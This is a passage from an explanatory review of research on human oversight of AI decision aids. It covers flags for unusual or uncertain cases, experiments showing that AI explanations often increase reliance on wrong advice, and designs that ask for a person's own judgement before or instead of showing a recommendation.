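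The note in the fourth experiment also worked under ideal conditions, because the researchers wrote it by hand. It appeared on both odd flats and never on an ordinary one, so participants had no chance to learn to ignore it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) offers a loose parallel from another kind of task, in which the judges were two language models instead of people. On inputs unlike the training data, the judges were right 30% of the time without a written explanation and 15% with one.

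Readable models can still help the people who review them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their trap only because they had read the weights and seen how an extra bathroom would change the predicted price. They suggest, but did not test, hiding the weights from operators until someone asks to see them.

### How software could produce the note

The simplest check is for missing inputs. Software often fills a gap with an average value, so if nobody measured a patient's blood pressure, the software may score the patient as if it were normal. A useful note would name the missing measurement. A range check compares each input with set limits, and it would have caught the zeros entered for normal heart rates in the pneumonia records.

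A range check would probably miss the three-bathroom flat, however, because three bathrooms are unusual only in a flat with few bedrooms. A developer could write a rule that flags any flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms. But a studio has one bathroom and no separate bedroom, so the rule would also flag every studio, including three of the twenty ordinary flats in the first experiment. Exempting flats with a single bathroom solves this, but somebody has to think of both the rule and the exemption.

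Measuring the distance from the training data requires less foresight. The software finds the most similar past case and raises a flag if even that one is far away. The twenty ordinary flats can stand in for training data. We compare flats by bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, measuring each difference in standard deviations so that the larger numbers for floor area do not dominate the result. The ordinary one-bedroom flat in the table above is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. The two-bathroom flat is 1.5 away, and the three-bathroom flats are 2.8 and 3.3 away. None of the twenty ordinary flats is more than 1.2 from its nearest neighbour, so a limit of 1.3 would flag all three odd flats and none of the ordinary ones.

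That example makes the check look more effective than it would usually be, because it uses only the three inputs that matter. With dozens of inputs, one strange combination can be hard to notice among many ordinary values. The formula can also be right about an unusual flat or wrong about an ordinary one. One of the ordinary flats, with three bedrooms and 1,530 square feet, sold for $560,000 more than the formula's price, a slightly larger error than the $541,000 on the two-bathroom flat. The limit of 1.3 would not have flagged it.

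The software could also show the operator the most similar cases and the model's error on each. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), people estimated house prices using similar houses. Some noticed that the AI's errors on those houses were all in the same direction, and adjusted their own estimates to compensate. Knowing that a similar two-bathroom flat had sold for little more than half its predicted price would probably help someone judge the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat.

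### When equally accurate models disagree

Developers can also train several models and look for cases where the models' predictions differ. Models with the same overall accuracy often differ on individual cases. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, turn this into a rule for sending cases to a person. It applies to yes-or-no questions on which each of M models gives a probability. For a case x, let f̄(x) be the average of the models' probabilities. The software also makes S slightly altered copies of the case, v₁ to v_S. The score is

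c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − (1/MS) Σₖ Σⱼ |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|.

The part before the minus sign is the ensemble margin, which measures how far the average is from an even split. The part after it is the local variability, or how much the models' probabilities change, on average, when the input changes slightly. A case gets a high score if the models lean clearly one way and small changes make little difference. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to a person. (One formula in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its algorithm has it right.)

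The rule can fail by referring a correct prediction to a person for checking or by letting a wrong one through unchecked. Banerjee and colleagues measure the first failure, audit cost, as a share of all correct predictions and the second, audit risk, as a share of all wrong ones.

In this example with invented numbers, three models estimate the probability that each of four patients has sepsis. The average estimate is above one half for every patient, and the threshold is 0.25.

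| Patient | Models' probabilities | Margin | Variability | Score | Has sepsis? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.41 | yes | rightly accepted |
| B | 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 | no | error referred |
| C | 0.85, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 | yes | needless referral |
| D | 0.96, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 | no | missed error |

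The three models agree about patient C, but their answers are unstable. If the software makes two altered copies of C's record, the probabilities might change by 0.20 and 0.14 for the first model, 0.15 and 0.19 for the second, and 0.16 and 0.18 for the third. These six changes average 0.17, which is enough to bring the score below the threshold. The audit cost is one of two correct predictions and the audit risk is one of two wrong ones, so both are 50%. Catching the error on patient D would take a threshold above 0.42, which would send all four patients to a person.

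Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on several tasks. In one, models had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. The team trained a large number of versions of a language model, changing only the random choices made in training, and kept 100 whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best. Adding up the outcomes they report gives these figures per 1,000 sentence pairs:

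| Models used | Needless referrals | Errors referred | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 83 | 68 |
| 10 | 195 | 111 | 29 |
| 100 | 253 | 127 | 17 |

Using 100 models instead of one cut missed errors by three-quarters but raised total referrals from 207 to 380, which is between three and four extra checks for each missed error avoided. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models, which matters to an organisation that pays to run every model. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how many people are available to check. With 100 models, two in three referrals were unnecessary. That is a worse rate than at the hospital of Mitchell, the intensive care nurse, who estimated that one in two alerts there was false.

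Referral does make the operator's task easier in one respect, because the models are wrong more often on the referred pairs. Over all 1,000 pairs, the 100 models together were right about 86% of the time. By the rule in the first section, an operator's catch rate would need to be about six times the false override rate for overrides to improve accuracy. Among the 380 referred pairs, the models were right 67% of the time, so the catch rate would need to be just over twice the false override rate.

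The paper optimistically assumes that the person who receives a referral always gets it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When the display included the model's two leading answers, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. The operator also learns less from a bare referral than from the red note, because the note named the bedrooms and bathrooms, while a low score doesn't show where to look.

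### Errors on which all the models agree

A disagreement flag cannot catch the mistake about Patient D in the example. All three models were confident and small changes made no difference, but all three were wrong. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree and still be wrong. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small set of models will very probably give a high score to any case that the whole family of similar models would score highly, but the whole family can share a mistake.

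Before rounding, the two price models put the larger three-bathroom flat at $1,516,000 and $1,475,960, a difference of less than 3%, so a disagreement flag would not go off. The researchers built in this agreement by giving both models the same weight for bathrooms, but models trained on the same records can also agree without anyone intending it. In the pneumonia data, for example, the asthma pattern turned up in the learned rules, in logistic regression and in the later additive model.

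The other checks would not have caught it either. Asthma is common, so such a patient would not be far from the training data, and no value would be missing or out of range. Likewise, if a model has no input for kidney function, the software will not report a missing value when a dialysis patient arrives.

Training more models in the same way does little to catch errors of this kind. Models built from different records or inputs are more likely to disagree where one of them is wrong. An organisation can also have a person check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many errors get through. In the sentence task with 100 models, 17 of the 620 unflagged pairs were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about three errors. Comparing such a sample with the recorded outcomes would not expose the asthma pattern, though, because the outcomes fit that pattern.

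## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

The weights in the flat-pricing experiments accurately showed how the model reached its prices, yet people who saw them corrected an absurd price less than people who didn't. Many newer systems instead show a rationale written by a language model. Sentences are easier to read than weights, so an operator might notice more easily when the reasons make no sense. Several experiments have tested this by giving people wrong advice with and without an explanation.

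Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, because an explanation can raise it without helping anyone find a mistake. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people follow its advice 8 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.75 × 8 = 6 points because people follow more of the right advice, and falls by 0.25 × 8 = 2 points because they also follow more of the wrong advice. The net gain is 4 points, but the share of wrong advice that people reject has dropped by 8 points. A hospital that measured only accuracy might think its staff had become better at checking the advice, when they were just following it more often.

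### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured how often doctors follow wrong advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using an X-ray, a short case history and a piece of advice. The advice was wrong for two patients picked at random. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

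Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. The other doctors did worse, with 42% giving the wrong diagnosis both times and 17% rejecting the wrong advice both times. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but the supposed source made no difference to their diagnoses. Like Skitka's students, they doubted the source in general but still followed it in particular cases. The experiment varied the supposed source of the advice but not whether it came with an explanation, so it is only a starting point for judging whether explanations help.

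Jabbour and colleagues varied whether clinicians saw an explanation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw which regions of the X-ray had contributed most to the prediction.

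Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points without the highlighted regions and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without the highlighted regions and by 9.1 points with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The highlighted regions could have exposed the bias, because they had little to do with the disease, but most of the loss in accuracy remained when clinicians saw them.

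### Written reasons for a prescription

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations of AI advice on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, choosing each time among five drugs, only one of which was right. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice came from the model's own mistakes. On ten similar questions without advice, the students averaged 61.7% correct.

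For each case, the students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw the advice and divided the points again. They earned more if they had put more points on the right drug. Half of them saw only the advice, and the other half also saw a paragraph of reasons.

When the advice was right, students gave the right drug an average of 87.4 points without an explanation and 93.7 with one. When the advice was wrong, they gave it 14.3 points without an explanation and 9.4 with one. Explanations still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points, because the advice was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. With effects of this size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 44% of the time. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues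 report a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size.

The results depended a lot on what the student thought before seeing the advice. The table shows the average points for the right drug afterwards.

| Student's first choice | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
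| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

A hospital that wants its staff to catch errors relies on people who already have the right answer when they see wrong advice. Students in that position did 14 points worse with explanations. Explanations helped almost exclusively the students who had started out wrong, who needed the advice more than they needed to question it.

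Some students saw a single recommended drug and others saw the top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points that students who saw probabilities gave the right drug by 6.6, from 18.2 without an explanation to 11.6 with one. Among students who saw one drug, the drop was 3.1 points, from 10.4 to 7.3, which could be chance. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to make people more careful, and they suggest that a convincing explanation makes people falsely certain despite the stated doubt. But the students who saw probabilities also had more points to lose, and even with explanations they gave the right drug slightly more points than the others did. The probabilities may therefore still have offered a little protection, though they also made students slower to accept right advice.

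Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to the less able half of doctors. They estimate a gain in accuracy of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing explanations to everyone. However, the 4.7 points is an average over only the doctors who would see the explanations. Averaged over all doctors, the gain is about 2.3 points, so showing explanations to everyone would raise average accuracy more. Another proposal is to show explanations only when the AI is confident. In this experiment, the AI was right 74.4% of the time when it was confident, barely more often than usual, so this rule would not have screened out many misleading explanations.

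### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Proposals and applications often have no agreed right answer, unlike exam questions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 volunteers from its wider community. They made 3,002 decisions about whether entries were good enough for the next round, using 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity.

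The language model GPT-4 had recommended passing or failing each entry. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. As with the medical students, the errors were the model's own. According to the consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the researchers checked each decision for correctness against the verdicts of four experts.

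*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news report for iStart, quotes the latest version of the research. Recommendations without a rationale improved the evaluators' decisions, but those with a rationale did not, even though evaluators complied with them more. The extra compliance was mainly with advice to reject an entry. This helped when the advice was right, and Okoone reports that evaluators let fewer weak entries through. But evaluators given a rationale were also less likely to override wrong advice, so they rejected substantially more entries that the experts would have kept.

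The conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported that evaluators did better with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice came with a rationale. The latest version reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. Both versions describe an experiment with 228 evaluators and 48 entries, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis. Both also report that adding rationales did not improve decisions, and this is the safer conclusion. The claim that rationales cancel out the benefit of the advice depends more on how the researchers scored the decisions. It also depends on the four experts, who could not know which early-stage projects would succeed.

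### More compliance, with or without persuasion

The catch rate can be calculated directly from an experiment on used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. None were dealers, but all had bought or assessed a used car before. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers had compared the model's verdicts with those of three car experts and selected the listings so that exactly a quarter of the advice was wrong.

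Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a detectable difference. Accuracy rose by about three points, but only because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. By the rule in the first section, overriding a system that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than three times the false override rate. The catch rate was only 1.3 times the false override rate without explanations and 1.5 times with them, so in both cases people would have done better to follow all the advice.

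The researchers also tried splitting the advice by type of data. Some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs, another based on the technical details, and the overall verdict. This made people follow more right advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but override less wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The split display made almost no difference when the photograph and technical verdicts disagreed, but when they agreed, it cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

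People apparently took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen listings so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Disagreement might be a more useful warning in a real system, where it could indicate lower accuracy, but participants saw nothing on the screen that explained how to interpret it.

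If rationales work by persuading people, their wording might matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. It was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, and its errors were again genuine mistakes. It also wrote neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations for each prediction. The 320 online participants saw either one of these kinds of explanation or the prediction alone. Explanations made participants follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, but this feedback was not enough to make them more selective about following the AI, at least over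 20 cases.

### Explanations with the evidence at hand

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with a different result. The 208 participants, recruited online, each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. A mid-sized language model had labelled each claim true or false, and the researchers chose the claims so that four labels were right and four were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. Everyone could also open the two documents the model had used to reach its verdict.

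One group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Another saw reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the documents. The third group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
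| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

None of the differences in how often people used the verdicts was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to more reliance on wrong advice when people can look at the evidence. That is a fair reading, but each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is roughly eight percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one on the medical students. The experiment also does not show that the documents made the difference, because every group had them. And participants gave up nothing by deciding to do more research, whereas an operator with a queue of cases would have to find the time for it.

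Participants named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source, and only three people never opened one. Putting the text on the same screen probably helped, since most people in earlier studies didn't click on links to outside sources. But people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, so the explanation replaced some of the checking.

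### How a fluent rationale persuades

People who don't know an answer tend to hesitate, hedge or get details wrong, so a clear and confident explanation from a person suggests competence. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so its explanations will make readers who judge by fluency trust both answers more.

Khanna and colleagues express this as a formula. Let b be the student's belief in the recommended drug before seeing the advice, and p the probability that the system is right, as in the first section. The formula assumes that a wrong system is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. After the advice, the student's belief in the recommended drug is

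bpW / [bpW + (1 − b)(1 − p)/4].

The extra weight from the explanation is W = exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly that sways the student. When W = 1, the explanation has no effect, and the formula gives the ideal response to advice of known accuracy.

Suppose a student gives 60 points to the right drug and 10 to each of the others. The system, which is right 73% of the time, recommends one of the wrong drugs. With no explanation, the student should now give 55 points to the recommended drug and 30 to the right one. Some deference is reasonable because the system is usually right and the student wasn't sure. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight (W = 2), the wrong drug gets 71 points and the right one gets 20.

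The same doubling raises the right drug from 55 points to 71 for a student who starts with 60 points on a wrong drug and then sees right advice. If the student and the system agree on the right drug, its points rise only from 94 to 97. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the real results, in which explanations helped students who were wrong, misled students who were right, and changed little when both student and system were right.

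The formula depends on the reasons given for wrong answers sounding as good as those given for right ones. If the reasons for wrong answers sounded worse, it would be sensible to give weight to the explanation. Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because students' beliefs moved further after wrong advice than after right advice. That argument is weaker, because many students had already chosen the right drug, so right advice could not move their beliefs much further.

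Persuasion may be only part of the cause, because a rationale also takes up attention. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study software that helps nurses plan shifts, and found that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. It found no significant change in how much advice they accepted, so looking less at the plan does not always change decisions. According to Wright, the MIT Solve researchers nevertheless think something similar explains their result, with persuasive text replacing independent checking. Persuasion and reduced attention to the case would both lower the catch rate, but they call for different remedies. Toning down the language might reduce persuasion, but restoring the checking would require giving people a reason to look back at the case.

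There is some evidence that knowledge of the subject helps protect people from wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. For laypeople, written explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. DHInsights, apparently writing about the same study, reports that explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but made their confidence better match whether they were right. This is useful if a doctor who feels unsure then orders another test.

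Among Khanna and colleagues' students, ability gave less protection. Those who were more able but less confident than average lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, with their points on the right drug falling from 22.4 to 10.0. But ability was defined by how often students' first choices were right, so the more able students necessarily had more to lose. The groups were also small, and the comparison was exploratory. A fifth-year student may well pick the right drug without knowing enough to refute a confidently worded paragraph for another.

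### When checking costs less than solving

Some researchers attribute these disappointing results more to the kind of explanation used than to explanations in general. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Highlighting the AI's route did little to reduce reliance on wrong answers in easy mazes, which people could solve for themselves. It helped in hard mazes, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one.

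Checking advice is worthwhile if it takes less time than people would lose, on average, by accepting the advice unchecked. Suppose one answer in four is wrong and each accepted error causes 20 minutes of extra work, an average loss of 5 minutes. If the only way to check is to solve the task, and that takes 10 minutes, a sensible person accepts the advice without checking. An explanation that they can check in 2 minutes makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes 8 minutes to check does not. If the task takes only 3 minutes, they may as well solve it themselves, and the explanation adds little.

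Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves the decisions people make with a system only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that for many tasks no form of explanation does this. On this view, even an accurate account of how the model works can be useless to an operator, who needs to know about the case rather than the model.

One claim used by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could run until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false, with the explanation that the claim misrepresented a longer passage, according to which a good wind site could generate that much energy "in three years or less". A reader can find the sentence in the document and see that it contradicts the claim, which takes much less time than researching wind power.

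The check can also expose a mistake. For the same claim, the explanation of the model's uncertainty quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support. The words come from a headline that begins by denying that a professor said this, so anyone who opened the document could see that the model had reversed the meaning by cutting the quotation.

Khanna and colleagues print a model's explanation of its drug recommendation for a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack. The model gave a 70% chance that atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, was the right drug, and a 30% chance for fenofibrate, which mainly lowers other blood fats called triglycerides. The reasons in the explanation were his cholesterol, his very high triglycerides, and the claim that statins such as atorvastatin should take priority in patients at such high risk. A student can confirm in seconds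 that the test results match the case, but they would match equally well if fenofibrate were the right drug. The choice depends on which problem to treat first, and a student can't check that without already knowing enough to choose the drug unaided.

A check has to be easy to do, and it has to be able to fail when the answer is wrong. If a system is right 75% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. Suppose every right answer passes the check but only half of the wrong ones do. The odds that a passing answer is right are then 6 to 1, or about 86%. If all the wrong answers pass as well, the odds stay at 3 to 1, and the person has become more confident without learning anything about whether the answer is right. Checking the test results in the statin example is a check of this kind.

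The experiments fit this view fairly well, but none of those with written rationales tests it directly. Warren and colleagues' explanations were the easiest to check and showed no clear harm, but the experiment had no group without documents. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early analysis of the MIT Solve experiment by Lane and colleagues, offers suggestive evidence. It distinguished criteria that evaluators could settle using the facts of an entry from those that called for personal judgement. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on matters of judgement, but made no significant difference on matters of fact. When the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were also more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. However, people who already had doubts may have clicked more, and later versions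 of the research draw other conclusions, so the view still needs a proper test.

Such a test would compare two equally fluent explanations of the same advice, only one of which pointed to something people could look up. It would have to include wrong advice supported by genuine quotations that leave out opposing evidence, because finding a quotation in a document shows only that the quotation is genuine. For a sepsis alert, a checkable explanation might list the heart rate and temperature that triggered it, with the time of each reading. A nurse could then spot an old or mistyped value by glancing at the monitor.

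## Asking for a person's own judgement first

Operators receive an explanation together with the answer it supports, so they already have that answer in mind when they examine the case. One proposal for avoiding this is to delay the recommendation, and another is to omit it and show only evidence. The apartment-pricing experiments gave tentative evidence that order matters, since showing the model's weights did no harm to people who had estimated every price beforehand.

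### Holding the advice back

Doctors already had routines for interrupting a hasty diagnosis, such as checklists, a deliberate pause, or a rule that they must first exclude an alternative. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead form a general view of how good the system is. The mere presence of an explanation can make that view more favorable.

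In one experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

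Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either recorded their own answer and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
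| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right, which offset most of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

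Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the advice was wrong. The average ratings were closer than this suggests. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system often, forcing scored 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that could be chance. People did find forcing more complex, though. Forcing also seemed to be more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking. Their rate of fully correct answers after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, again possibly by chance. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient.

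### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two hypothetical friends. Bluster always says what you should do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision-support systems are like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's recommendation. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives no recommendation and lets the operator choose which options to examine.

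His example is a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. Suppose the doctor and the software both favour basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Under the usual design, the software names this condition and gives four reasons: the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. The doctor checks them, finds they are all true, and accepts the diagnosis without the software pointing out anything that doesn't fit.

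Under Miller's design, the software highlights three of the seven conditions as plausible, including basal cell carcinoma and melanoma, a more dangerous cancer. The doctor opens basal cell carcinoma and sees the same four points in its favour, but also three against it: the lesion is asymmetric, it itches, and it has recently changed colour. Asymmetry and a changing colour are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor has a reason to open that option next. The doctor may still diagnose basal cell carcinoma, but will have seen the evidence against it.

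The software still influences the decision, because it highlights some conditions and supplies the evidence. If it wrongly rates melanoma as unlikely, the doctor will see the evidence for melanoma only by opening an option that the software hasn't highlighted. Miller warns that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design probably takes more effort to use. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore.

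Tests of the idea have given conflicting results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which people sorted houses into three price bands. Giving them evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions and took no extra time. Kornowicz then asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

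People who could open evidence for and against a stranger having a high income scored 0.230, the worst of five groups (lower is better). Those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173, the best, and people without AI scored 0.200. Each person made only four estimates, so these differences could be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit from offering the evidence. Decisions took about 52 seconds with the evidence available and 41 with a recommendation alone. Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence did so for all four strangers. When describing how they had decided, people in this group also mentioned about half as many facts about the strangers as people without AI did, although the design was meant to make them think about the case.

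Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy might not show. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, most of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no AI, but recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before they answered yes. The measure of this threshold is

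c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes that people report, F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which is not a detectable change.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it might sometimes be an improvement. The baseline value of c was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. Someone with that threshold and a fairly modest ability to tell whether a theme is present (Z(H) − Z(F) = 1) would report 25% of real themes and 5% of absent ones. Lowering c by 0.34 raises these to 37% and 9%. If half the sets contain the theme, accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. A police analyst matching suspects might consider the extra false alarms unacceptable, while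 a nurse watching for sepsis might welcome the extra detections. The design without a recommendation was also slow, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

### Pilots choosing where to land

The participants in those experiments were not experts in the task. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a related design on 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an airport when their flight could not reach its destination. There were four versions of the software, each used by eight pilots:

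- One recommended up to three airports once the emergency had begun.
- One made no recommendation, but marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow and red throughout the flight.
- One gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- One only listed the facts about each airport.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software favoured Hanover, the usual alternative. Other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, but the software did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in its table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did four with hints, three with both, and one with only the facts. The groups are too small to rank the three AI versions, and only the version with recommendations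 alone was significantly worse than the list of facts. Three of the pilots with recommendations alone set them aside to think for themselves, and two of those three thought of the traffic.

The result for hints shows a difficulty with Miller's proposal, which is that choosing what to highlight is a form of advice, even when the software recommends nothing. Berlin was a good choice, but its runway was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots without the colours mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many who saw the red mark also considered the runway safe, but found the mark hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

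Hints may also help people form a judgement before they need it. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Many had already planned where they would go in an emergency, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan.

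Some pilots suggested showing the recommendation only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak first, so that the first officer doesn't hold back a useful objection after hearing the captain's opinion.

### Trainee teachers and heart sounds

Two experiments published in autumn 2026 tested asking for a person's judgement before showing them advice, and reached opposite results. For *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the advice agreed with a panel of experts, and half contained a planted error. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The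 misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

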